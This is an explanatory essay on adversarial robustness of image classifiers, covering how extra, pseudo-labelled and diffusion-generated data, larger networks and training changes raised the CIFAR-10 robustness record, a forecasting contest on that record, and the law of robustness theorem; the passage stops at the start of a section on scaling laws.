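On SVHN, machine-made labels worked almost as well as true ones. With 73,000 labelled pictures and a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3%. Adding 531,000 pictures with machine-made labels raised it to 86.0%, and using the true labels instead gave 86.4%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10. With only 4,000 labelled pictures, robust accuracy was 32.5% under a fairly weak attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled pictures raised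 it to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when those pictures had their true labels. The extra pictures helped even when the first classifier mislabelled nearly half of them.

The choice of pictures mattered more. Uesato and colleagues also drew on 80 Million Tiny Images, but kept only pictures whose original search terms matched a CIFAR-10 class, and ranked those with an ordinary ten-class classifier. They tested a 34-layer network under a strong attack called MultiTargeted and compared it with a TRADES network, which had 52.58% robust accuracy. Adding 100,000 pictures gave 52.64%, and 200,000 gave 53.35%. With 500,000, robust accuracy fell to 48.99%, which they attributed to the many off-topic pictures in the larger set. Most of the improvement came with deeper networks. With the same 200,000 pictures, a 70-layer network reached 55.04% and a 106-layer one 56.30%. They did not report results for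 those networks without the extra pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how much depth would have achieved alone. The 34-layer network was too small to make full use of the data, since its robust accuracy was low even on the training pictures.

Gowal and colleagues, who trained more than 150 robust models, made the cleanest comparison. They trained a WRN-28-10 ten times with the 500,000 extra images that Carmon and colleagues had selected and ten times without them. The extra images raised average robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41% and average clean accuracy from 84.85% to 90.93%. Robust accuracy varied by only a few tenths of a point between runs, though clean accuracy without the extra images varied by more than a point. The team then repeated the comparison with better training methods on a much larger network, WRN-70-16, which has 267 million weights. Its robust accuracy rose from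 57.14% to 65.87% with the extra images, a gain of 8.7 points compared with 7.6 for the smaller network.

Carmon and colleagues tried smaller samples of their set and found that 100,000 pictures gave about half the benefit of 500,000. Extrapolating that trend suggested that another 8-point gain would take a very large number of pictures. They did not trust the extrapolation, because they had not adjusted the training to each amount of data and larger networks might benefit from more data. They could not test it directly, because 80 Million Tiny Images had few suitable pictures left.

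### Pictures from a generator

Researchers next tried to get more out of the original 50,000 pictures. Ordinary training often uses augmentation, meaning altered copies of the training pictures, but several groups had found that anything beyond small shifts and mirror images did not help adversarial training. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that stronger augmentation does help when combined with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses that average for testing. Averaging works best when the successive versions of the network are about equally good, so it helps much less when robust accuracy is falling. CutMix, which replaces part of one picture with part of another, prevented the fall. Together, CutMix and weight averaging raised the best robust accuracy achieved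 without outside pictures from 57.14% to 60.07%.

That still left a large gap to the networks trained on extra photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that augmented pictures stay too close to their originals. To check, they took 10,000 pictures of each kind and found the most similar CIFAR-10 picture to each. The closest match for a photograph from the web collection was about as likely to be a test picture as a training picture. Augmented pictures mostly matched training pictures, so they covered little of the variety in the test set.

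A generator can produce more varied pictures. Rebuffi and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into pictures resembling its training data. Theirs was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Adding its pictures to the classifier's training data brought robust accuracy to 63.58%, and adding CutMix raised it to 64.20% on a WRN-70-16. A 106-layer network trained with a million generated pictures reached 64.58%. In October 2021, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reported 66.10%, almost 9 points above the best earlier result without outside pictures. Its RobustBench entry lists a WRN-70-16 and 100 million generated pictures. Even unrealistic pictures drawn from a simple random distribution improved robustness somewhat.

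These results complicate the explanation that CIFAR-10 is too small. Schmidt and colleagues' bound applies to any way of learning from a fixed set of examples, including training a generator on them and then learning from its output. If 50,000 pictures had contained too little information for more than 57% robust accuracy, no generator trained on them could have raised the figure to 66%. So at least part of the apparent shortage of data arose because earlier training methods did not use all the information in the pictures. However, the design of a diffusion model builds in some assumptions about what pictures look like, which may also have supplied information.

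Better generators continued to help. In February 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues switched to a newer diffusion model in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Trained with 50 million generated images, their WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy. It was the first model trained without outside photographs to beat every model that had used them.

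### The record from 2017 to 2022

The table shows the best AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 over time, which professional forecasters also tried to predict. The last column gives the best robust accuracy at each date among models that used no outside images, including models trained on generated images. All scores are percentages, and dates are those of first publication. Scores up to March 2021 come from the version of the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues published in 2021.

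| Date | Record holder | Outside pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best without outside pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| January 2019 | Hendrycks and colleagues | ImageNet, shrunk | 87.11 | 54.92 | 53.08 |
| May 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 | 89.69 | 59.53 | 53.08 |
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 500,000 | 91.10 | 65.87 | 57.14 |
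| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 500,000 | 92.23 | 66.56 | 64.58 |
| December 2022 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 500,000 | 92.23 | 66.56 | 66.10 |

Every record after the first used images from outside CIFAR-10, but data was only one of several things that changed between records. Experiments by Gowal and colleagues let us split the total gain of 22.5 points into steps. Some of these figures come from their own set of attacks, which agreed with AutoAttack to within 0.1 points on the two models they checked.

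| Step | Robust accuracy (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Network of Mądry and colleagues | 44.04 | |
| Improved basic training, WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 only | 50.80 | 6.8 |
| 500,000 extra photographs | 58.41 | 7.6 |
| Further improvements in training, same network size | 62.76 | 4.4 |
| Larger network, WRN-70-16 | 65.87 | 3.1 |
| CutMix | 66.56 | 0.7 |

Training methods account for about 12 of the 22.5 points, data for 7.6 and network size for 3.1. Further training improvements included the TRADES loss, weight averaging and a smoother activation function, the simple operation that a network applies between its layers. Some of these may have helped more because of the extra photographs, so the split between data and method is approximate.

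How the gain splits between data and size also depends on which is added first, because each increases the benefit of the other. Without extra pictures, going from 186 million to 267 million weights raised robust accuracy only from 56.82% to 57.14%. Extra data can also make up for a smaller network. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a small 18-layer network with generated pictures and reached 56.66%, almost the same as the 267-million-weight network trained on only the original pictures.

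The record supports the direction of Christiano's guess about adversarial training, since the gap between clean and robust accuracy shrank from 43 points to 26. It does not support the other prediction, that undefended models become robust as they see more data. The undefended network on the leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues also measured 0% robust accuracy for an undefended network after adding half a million pictures.

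Even with adversarial training, the best model at the end of 2022 still failed on 33.4% of CIFAR-10 test pictures. It misclassified 7.8% without any attack, and AutoAttack or a similar attack could make it misclassify another 25.7%. More data also helped on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size but a hundred classes, yet the best model on the 2021 leaderboard still failed on nearly two thirds of them. Its robust accuracy was 36.88%, compared with 30.03% for the same method without outside pictures.

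## The forecasting contest on CIFAR-10 robustness

The CIFAR-10 record set in March 2021 still stood at the end of 2022. Professional forecasters had expected faster progress. In August 2021 a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

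One benchmark measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other three measured performance without an attacker. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level, and Something Something v2 tests video recognition.

Between 60 and 70 people took part, and entries closed at the end of September. For each benchmark and date, they gave a probability for each range of scores. Platforms like Hypermind usually pay by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters earn most on average by reporting their true beliefs. The prizes were small, at $5,000 per benchmark across all four dates, or an average of about $20 per person per date, with more money on the later dates.

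### The results of June 2022

Steinhardt compared the first forecasts with the results in July 2022.

| Benchmark | Crowd forecast (%) | Result (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the crowd's 90% prediction intervals. The MATH score was already close to the 52% the crowd had forecast for 2025. The crowd had considered the other two results possible, though they fell towards the edges of its forecast distributions.

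Robustness was the only benchmark on which AI systems did worse than forecast. Steinhardt called this "somewhat worrying" because it suggested that the capabilities of machine learning systems were advancing quickly but their safety properties slowly.

### A record that did not move

By this measure, robustness had not improved, although Steinhardt described progress as somewhat slower than predicted. The forecasters had expected a gain of 3.8 points in about ten months, but the 66.6% is the score that Rebuffi and colleagues had published in March 2021, five months before the contest opened. *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on Nicholas Carlini's website, contains a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from about early 2024. The six models on it that score higher than 66.56% all come from papers listed under 2023 or 2024.

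The record could hardly have gone down either, because it falls only if someone finds a stronger attack on the leading model. The 66.6% result was therefore close to the worst possible.

One model from the contest's first year appeared to beat the forecast. Kang and colleagues took the record-holding network and added a component meant to make small disturbances die out. They presented it at a conference in late 2021, and the leaderboard lists its robust accuracy under AutoAttack as 71.28%. But pictures altered to fool the original network also fooled the new one, and adding this attack to the evaluation lowered its robust accuracy to 64.20%, below that of the original network. If the contest had counted AutoAttack scores alone, robustness would have been slightly above the forecast, and results on all four benchmarks would have exceeded expectations.

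The forecast was reasonable. The record had risen by 22.5 points between June 2017 and March 2021, or half a point a month. At that rate it would have gained about 5 more points by June 2022, and the crowd expected less. However, the gains had come in jumps. The record had also stayed the same for a year and a half after Mądry and colleagues set it in 2017, then risen by almost 11 points at once. A careful forecaster in 2021 might have given a large probability to no change and spread the rest over gains of several points.

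Hypermind's interface made such a forecast hard to enter. Eli Lifland, a participant, complained that it limited how wide a distribution could be and did not let forecasters combine several curves, as Metaculus, another forecasting site, did. A single smooth curve centred near 70% cannot give 66.6% a fair chance without also giving some chance to lower scores, which were almost impossible. The crowd's distribution is therefore a poor guide to how surprised its members were. Wider curves would have made the miss look even less remarkable.

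The contest also tracked only the best score, so it missed some progress among lower-scoring models. In October 2021, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* brought the best model trained without outside photographs to within half a point of the record. On the smaller WRN-28-10 network, it raised the best score with generated pictures from 60.97% to 63.38%.

### The later dates

Steinhardt's next review, in August 2023, covered only MATH and MMLU, so the robustness results here come from the leaderboard. On 30 June 2023 the record was 70.69%, which Wang and colleagues had reached in February. Robust accuracy therefore reached the crowd's forecast for June 2022 seven to eight months late. The crowd's forecast for June 2023 was also too high, unless the forecasters expected almost no progress in the year after June 2022.

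In a 2025 copy of the list that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software, the best score is 73.71%, from a 2024 paper. If the record had risen by 3.8 points every year from August 2021, it would have reached about 78% in June 2024 and 82% in June 2025. Those figures extend the crowd's first forecast; nobody made them as forecasts. The record rose by only about 7 points in almost four years, so the shortfall grew, and no late breakthrough closed it.

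On the other benchmarks, the forecasters kept erring in the opposite direction. In a new round of forecasts in August 2022, Hypermind's crowd again greatly underestimated progress on MMLU. Its median had been 72.5% that July, when Steinhardt published his own forecast and said the crowd's seemed too low. The result in June 2023 was 86.4%. The crowd did better on MATH, where the result of 69.6% fell within its range. Steinhardt ranked Hypermind last of the groups he compared, behind Metaculus, his own forecasts, and the experts and experienced forecasters in a separate tournament. He later wrote that the people Hypermind had recruited seemed "not super good at AI questions", or else hadn't tried hard enough.

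### Was safety falling behind?

A missed forecast is weak evidence of slow progress, because the forecast may have been too optimistic. If the crowd had predicted 66.6%, it would have been exactly right, and the record would still not have moved. Lifland expected slower progress than the crowd did on every benchmark in the contest. Progress was slower than the crowd expected on robustness but faster on all the others, so his being right about the direction on robustness is little evidence that he understood it better. The actual scores are better evidence for Steinhardt's inference than the forecasting errors.

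Even the scores depended heavily on timing. The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model with additional training on mathematical text, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. Google released it on 30 June 2022, the cutoff date for the forecasts. If it had come out a day later, MATH would have fallen almost 6 points short of its forecast, a bigger miss than the one on robustness. Steinhardt remarked on how much difference one day had made. Robustness would then not have been the only benchmark below its forecast, though MMLU would still have beaten its forecast by 10 points.

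Timing matters less over a longer period, so the next table compares the best scores in August 2021 with those in June 2023. The last column shows the drop in the failure rate as a share of its 2021 level, which makes benchmarks with different starting points somewhat easier to compare.

| Benchmark | August 2021 (%) | June 2023 (%) | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9 | 69.6 | 67% |
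| MMLU | 49.8 | 86.4 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 66.6 | 70.7 | 12% |

Some of the remaining CIFAR-10 failures may be unavoidable. Steinhardt used 90% as a rough figure for expert performance on all four benchmarks. By June 2023, progress on CIFAR-10 robustness had closed 18% of the gap to that ceiling, compared with 75% for MATH and 91% for MMLU. Neither the choice of scale nor the date of one paper can explain a difference this large.

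The evidence that forecasters underestimated capabilities also comes from more than one contest. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a separate team of forecasters with a good record, to predict MATH scores for 2026, using a tool that accepted any distribution. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast, so neither Hypermind's interface nor its low pay can explain the surprise. In another tournament, held between June and October 2022, 169 experienced forecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI and other risks. Both groups underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Steinhardt reported no similar second forecast for robustness.

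Steinhardt's wider claim, about safety properties in general, needs more evidence than this one benchmark. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't measure whether a language model tells the truth or follows its developers' instructions, and those properties could improve faster or slower. It is also hard to separate safety from subject matter in the contest's results. The two big surprises, MATH and MMLU, both involved language models, which were improving unusually fast, while the two benchmarks based on images or video both ended within 4 points of their forecasts. Part of the contrast Steinhardt saw may therefore have been between language and vision. A fairer test would have compared robust accuracy with ordinary accuracy on images, or measured how well the new language models resisted attack.

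Differences in effort are another possible explanation. Researchers had studied adversarial examples extensively, and Croce and colleagues cite a list of more than 3,000 papers on the subject, though the number of papers is a poor measure of the money and computing power behind the best result. Companies were spending money on larger language models for many purposes, and a better general model usually scored higher on MMLU too. OpenAI's GPT-4 set the 2023 MMLU record with five example questions in its prompt and no training aimed at the test. But a higher robustness score required training a classifier specifically to resist attacks, with little prospect of selling the result. If companies had spent as much on robust classifiers as on language models, the record would probably have risen faster, though the contest can't show by how much.

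This explanation makes the result less worrying as a sign of what researchers could achieve if they tried. It is also evidence against the expectation that adversarial examples would fade as a side effect of general progress. The benchmark did not require adversarial training, so an ordinary network made robust by size or data alone could have taken the record. But every model near the top of the leaderboard had been deliberately trained to resist attack.

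## Larger networks: experiments and a theorem about parameter count

Larger networks account for about 3 of the 22.5 points by which the CIFAR-10 robustness record rose between 2017 and 2021. That estimate comes from a single comparison, in which the training set included half a million extra photographs. Other experiments tested a wider range of network sizes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021), which Branwen cited in 2022, proves that a network needs far more weights to fit its training data smoothly than to fit it at all.

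### A hundred times as many weights

Mądry and colleagues began with MNIST, a set of 60,000 small grey training pictures of handwritten digits, and a tiny network with one layer of 2 filters (pattern detectors that slide across the picture), one of 4, and then 64 ordinary units. They doubled all of these numbers repeatedly and trained each version against PGD, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The smallest versions learned to give every picture the same label, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. An attack can't change a constant answer, which is right about 10% of the time with ten classes. Bubeck and Sellke later estimated from a graph of the results that robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 weights, and reached roughly 95% at 3 million.

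On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard network with a version ten times as wide. Widening a network increases both the inputs and the outputs of most layers, so the wide network had about a hundred times as many weights, roughly 46 million against half a million. After adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under PGD was 43.7% for the standard network and 45.8% for the wide one. Clean accuracy rose much more, from 79.4% to 87.3%. With ordinary training, the extra width raised clean accuracy from 92.7% to 95.2% and accuracy under PGD from 0.8% to 3.5%.

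The extra weights had a much larger effect on the training pictures, where the average loss under attack fell from 1.11 to 0.02 (guessing among ten classes gives 2.3). The wide network therefore had enough weights to fit its attacked training pictures, and most of its remaining error came from overfitting. Its training also ran past the point where robust accuracy usually peaks, so the gain of 2.1 points probably understates what the extra width could achieve.

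*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputes that larger networks are more robust. It found that widening a seven-layer network improved its resistance to the fast gradient sign method and PGD but made it more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack. This is a good reason not to judge the effect of size by one attack. The objection is weaker for the wide network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 46.8% accuracy when they ran PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss and did only slightly worse under AutoAttack.

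### From 152 layers to 638

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested deeper networks on ImageNet. They started from ResNet-152, a standard network already deep at 152 layers, and kept adding layers of the same kind. They trained each network only on attacked pictures, with a budget of 16/255, then tested it with 2,000 steps of PGD at the same budget.

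| Layers | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1 | 42.2 |
| 200 | 63.5 | 43.8 |
| 338 | 65.4 | 44.6 |
| 518 | 66.7 | 46.2 |
| 638 | 67.2 | 46.7 |

These scores are not comparable with RobustBench scores. The perturbation limit is four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, but the attack has to make the classifier choose a specific wrong class, picked at random, whereas AutoAttack succeeds with any wrong label. Making a classifier mistake a terrier for another breed of terrier is much easier than making it mistake the terrier for a randomly chosen object.

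Going from 152 to 338 layers raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points under ordinary training, compared with 3.3 points under adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack also rose by 2.4 points. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks deep enough for ordinary classification are still too shallow for adversarial training, because attacked pictures are more varied and harder to fit. Their deepest adversarially trained network was still less accurate on clean pictures than an ordinarily trained ResNet-152, which reached 78.9%.

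Some details of training mattered more than depth. When Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152 on an equal mixture of clean and attacked pictures, it kept 20.9% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack. Training only on attacked pictures raised this to 39.2%. They traced the difference to batch normalization, a step that rescales the values inside a network using averages over the current batch of pictures. Clean and attacked pictures produce different averages, and mixing them gave poor estimates for both. Fixing the averages for the last ten passes through the data added another 3 points, two thirds of the gain from adding 486 layers.

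A weaker attack of only 10 PGD steps would have hidden the problem, because the network trained on the mixture scored 56.2% against it and the one trained on attacked pictures alone scored 52.5%. The 638-layer network lost less accuracy as the attack got longer. It scored 47.1% after 500 steps and 46.7% after 2,000, so an even longer attack of the same kind would probably not have lowered its score much.

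### Depth and width together

Gowal and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison on CIFAR-10, training Wide ResNets with 28 to 46 layers and 10 to 20 times the basic width. The largest, WRN-46-20, has about 260 million weights. Under their own set of attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255, its robust accuracy was 53.24% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, compared with 50.80% for WRN-28-10. Adding the 500,000 extra photographs raised these figures to 61.14% and 58.41%. In both settings, each doubling of the number of weights added a little under 1 percentage point on average.

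The arrangement of the weights also made a difference. WRN-28-20 and WRN-46-15 both have about 146 million weights and take about as long to train, but the deeper, narrower WRN-46-15 was more robust by 0.96 points without the extra photographs and by 0.66 points with them. Differences this small need some caution because repeated runs of the same network also varied a little, and for every size but the smallest, Gowal and colleagues trained only two networks and reported the better one. Widening the network from WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-15 even lowered robust accuracy slightly.

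Better training could achieve about as much as some of these increases in size. Weight averaging added 1.4 points to the smallest network on CIFAR-10 alone, with almost no extra computation. Of two networks trained with all the improvements on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the larger had five times as many weights. Its robust accuracy was 1.2 points higher, and its clean accuracy was 0.3 points higher, at 93.13%.

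The next table shows how increasing network size affected the gap between clean and robust accuracy, which is roughly the share of images that a network classifies correctly before an attack but not after it.

| Experiment | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ten times wider | 79.4 → 87.3 | 43.7 → 45.8 | 35.7 → 41.5 |
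| Xie and Yuille, ImageNet, 152 to 638 layers | 62.1 → 67.2 | 42.2 → 46.7 | 19.9 → 20.5 |
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 alone, 36 to 260 million weights | 84.9 → 87.2 | 50.8 → 53.2 | 34.1 → 34.0 |
| Gowal and colleagues, the same networks with extra photographs | 90.9 → 92.1 | 58.4 → 61.1 | 32.5 → 30.9 |

Without extra data, larger networks classified more pictures correctly, but robust accuracy rose by about as much as clean accuracy or by less, so the gap between the two did not noticeably narrow in any of these experiments. Larger networks narrowed the gap only when trained with the extra photographs, and then by 1.6 points. This is consistent with Christiano's guess that adversarial training needs both a larger network and more data, and it gives little support to the idea that size alone is enough, even with adversarial training.

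### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem concerns how smooth a network can be. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of a function between any two inputs:

Lip(f) = max over x ≠ x′ of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖

Suppose a network outputs +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the sign of its output decides the label. If its Lipschitz constant is L, an attacker has to move a picture by at least 1/L in the ℓ2 norm to change its label. A small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees some robustness. A network can also be robust without one if its output changes sharply only at inputs too far from real pictures for an attacker to reach.

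The theorem gives a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant of any network with p weights that fits n training examples, each made up of d numbers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

Lip(f) ≥ η · √(nd/p)

The factor η is the noise level minus the network's training error. The noise level is the average squared error that even a perfect rule for predicting labels from images would have, because the labels are partly random. A network with a training error below the noise level must have memorised some of this randomness, and a larger η means that it fits the training data more closely.

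The inputs are scaled so that a typical input has length about 1. If p is about n, the Lipschitz constant is at least about √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 images. Bringing it down to about 1 takes roughly nd weights, about d times as many as fitting the examples takes. Bubeck and Sellke offered this as an explanation of why neural networks work well with many more weights than they need to fit their data. The abstract of a later version calls it a partial explanation.

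The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, that the labels contain some noise, and that the network's weights are not astronomically large. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that each satisfy it. Under isoperimetry, every function f with a Lipschitz constant of L stays close to its average on almost all inputs:

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−d·t² / (2cL²))

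Here c is a constant that depends on the distribution of the inputs. The formula implies f typically differs from its average by only about L/√d. This holds for points drawn from a normal distribution or spread evenly over a sphere. In many dimensions, a smooth function of such points is nearly constant, so it has difficulty fitting labels that vary randomly between points.

The proof uses a counting argument. A network's training error can fall below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the random part of the labels. The outputs of a single smooth function, chosen independently of the data, vary by about L/√d. Multiplying them by random noise and averaging over n examples gives about L/√(nd). The probability that this average reaches η by chance is roughly exp(−ndη²/L²).

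A network with p weights can represent many functions, and one of them might fit the data by chance. Rounding each weight to a fine grid leaves about exp(p) functions to consider, apart from a logarithmic factor in the exponent. One of these is likely to fit by chance only if p is at least about ndη²/L², and solving for L gives the law. If the functions need not be smooth, their outputs can vary by about 1 instead of L/√d. This removes the factor d, so about n weights are enough to fit the data.

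### How much depends on the assumptions

Later work has removed or weakened most of the assumptions. The limit on the size of the weights is necessary for three-layer networks, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed some with enormous weights that violate the law. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that two-layer networks need no such limit. For these networks, the law implies that a smooth fit takes about one neuron per training example. Shmalo (2026) proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*. The proof covers ReLU networks, in which each neuron's output is zero below a threshold and increases linearly above it.

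Shmalo's proof uses the fact that each such neuron puts a crease in the function. Creases in different places cannot cancel each other out, and a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot change slope by more than 2L at any crease. One can therefore rewrite the network with weights bounded in terms of L, however large the original weights are. The argument doesn't apply directly to neurons with a smooth response, because they create no creases.

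Isoperimetry matters more for pictures, because it is unclear whether photographs satisfy it. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang proved two laws without it. One replaces √(nd/p) with √(n/p), so a smooth fit requires only about n weights. Even the smallest network in Gowal and colleagues' experiment has over 700 times that many for CIFAR-10. The other law gives a lower limit of about n^(1/d), which does not depend on the number of weights. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 pictures and 3,072 dimensions, this limit is 1.004 before constants. The claim that a smooth fit needs d times as many weights therefore depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed.

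Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, showed that a weaker condition than isoperimetry is enough to keep the factor d. The probability that a smooth function deviates from its average may fall off more slowly than isoperimetry requires, provided the number of weights is not too large for the number of examples. For data made up of several groups, such as classes of pictures, Peter replaced the constant c of the worst group with an average over the groups. Peter also extended the law to networks with K outputs, where the lower limit on the ordinary Lipschitz constant may be smaller by a factor of √K, or about 3 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. This factor disappears when the noise in the labels doesn't depend on the picture.

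Other extensions bring the theorem closer to practice. Bubeck and Sellke used squared error, but most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2025) proved similar laws for a family of losses that, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), includes the common ones for classification. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) extended the theorem to pruned networks, which have had most of their weights removed. Their parameter count includes the information about the data that is contained in the choice of which weights to keep.

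A classifier's label jumps from one class to another, so its Lipschitz constant is not a useful measure. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), von Berg and colleagues instead used the distance from inputs to the nearest point where the label changes. For classifiers that derive their labels from a smooth score, they again found that a stable fit needs on the order of nd weights, which they describe as a necessary condition, as in the original theorem.

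### The count for MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues, but stressed that the comparison was speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels, so nd is 47 million. But pictures of digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, for which the law gives 1 to 10 million weights. In the experiments, networks became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million weights.

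The older rule of thumb, one weight per training example, predicts about 60,000 weights, which matches the experiments less closely. But the agreement is weak evidence for the law, because a tenfold range for the effective dimension makes the result easy to fit. The experiments also measured robust accuracy on new pictures in the ℓ∞ norm, while the theorem is about smoothness in the ℓ2 norm for a network that fits its training pictures.

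For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke took 14 million pictures of about 200,000 values each and assumed that the effective dimension is about a hundred times lower. By this estimate, a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion weights, but the networks people had trained robustly on ImageNet had 10 to 100 million. Bubeck and Sellke raised the possibility that good robust models for ImageNet did not yet exist simply because networks were too small. However, most of the robustly trained networks used the benchmark's standard set of 1.28 million pictures, not the full collection. For the standard set, the same reasoning gives about 1 to 10 billion weights.

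CIFAR-10 provides a better test, because researchers have trained networks on it that are larger than the law requires. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The WRN-70-16 of Gowal and colleagues has 267 million weights, 1.7 times as many, but its robust accuracy was only 57.20% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Their comparison of sizes also shows no jump near 154 million weights. Without extra training images, robust accuracy was 52.74% for WRN-46-15 (slightly under 154 million weights), 52.91% for WRN-34-20 (186 million) and 53.24% for WRN-46-20.

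A lower effective dimension makes it less plausible that the network failed because it was too small. Salvatore and colleagues estimated about 20 directions for photographs of one class. If d is about 20, the law requires about 1 million weights. WRN-28-10 has 36 times as many, yet the undefended version that Carmon and colleagues trained had no robust accuracy.

### Enough weights without robustness

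None of this contradicts the theorem, because having enough weights is necessary for a network to fit noisy data smoothly but doesn't guarantee that it will. Branwen's reading, that scaling far enough would be sufficient for robustness, needs some further reason why training would find the smooth fit.

Shmalo showed that smooth fits can exist at about the predicted size. If the examples are far enough apart in many dimensions, a two-layer network with two neurons per example can fit all of them with a bounded Lipschitz constant. Whether training finds such a fit depends on the type of network. According to Peter, Bombari and colleagues proved in 2023 that a random features model, in which the first layer is random and training changes only the last, stays fragile however many weights it has. In an idealised model of very wide networks, about nd weights were enough for robustness, given a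 suitable choice of neuron. These results concern mathematical models and the researchers' own measure of sensitivity, but they show that the number of weights alone does not determine whether a trained network is robust.

The law is also too loose to explain the measured effects of size. Peter worked out explicit constants for the original theorem, without trying to optimise them. With those constants and the most favourable values for everything else, the bound forces the Lipschitz constant above 1 on CIFAR-10 only for models with fewer than about 150 weights. For any real network, the proven lower bound is close to zero. Estimates such as those for MNIST and ImageNet use the formula √(nd/p) with an assumed constant of about 1 in front.

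Even under that assumption, the law requires more smoothness than the usual tests do. A Lipschitz constant of 1 would protect against changes about as large as the picture itself. The largest change within a budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, while a typical CIFAR-10 picture is about 14 away from the average one. A Lipschitz constant of about 8 would therefore be small enough, and the formula allows that once a network has nd/64 weights, or about 2.4 million. All the networks that Gowal and colleagues compared are far above this number. The two CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues fall on either side of it. The narrow one, with half a million weights, could not fit its attacked training pictures, but the wide one, with 46 million, could. This result is consistent with the estimate, but also with any other threshold between those two sizes.

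The theorem does not cover robustness on new pictures, which the wide network lacked. Adding 500,000 photographs to CIFAR-10 raises nd to 1.7 billion, more than six times the number of weights in WRN-70-16. Adding 100 million generated pictures raises it to about 300 billion, more than a thousand times the number of weights. Robust accuracy rose from 57% to about 66% in each case, partly because of better training. If it depended on having enough weights relative to nd, both additions should have lowered it.

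One reason is that the law applies only if a network fits its training data below the noise level, and a network doesn't have to fit all those pictures that closely. Also, another classifier labelled the extra photographs, and it always gives the same picture the same label. Its labels can be wrong, but they aren't random in the theorem's sense, so there is little noise to memorise.

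## How far more compute could go: fitted scaling laws

Larger networks and more data both made adversarial training work better, but the best CIFAR-10 model at the end of 2022 still failed on a third of test pictures. Whether more computation could close that gap is a question about models that nobody has trained. Researchers approach such questions with scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of models of several sizes and then used to estimate the results of larger ones. The usual form is

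y = a + b·x^(−c)

Here y measures error, and x is the number of weights, training pictures or arithmetic operations. Researchers fit the constants a, b and c to their measurements. As x grows, y falls towards the floor a, and the exponent c determines how quickly. If c is 0.1, x must be 1,024 times as large to halve the part of the error above the floor. Researchers often test the formula by leaving the largest models out of the fit and checking whether it predicts their error.

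### The first fits

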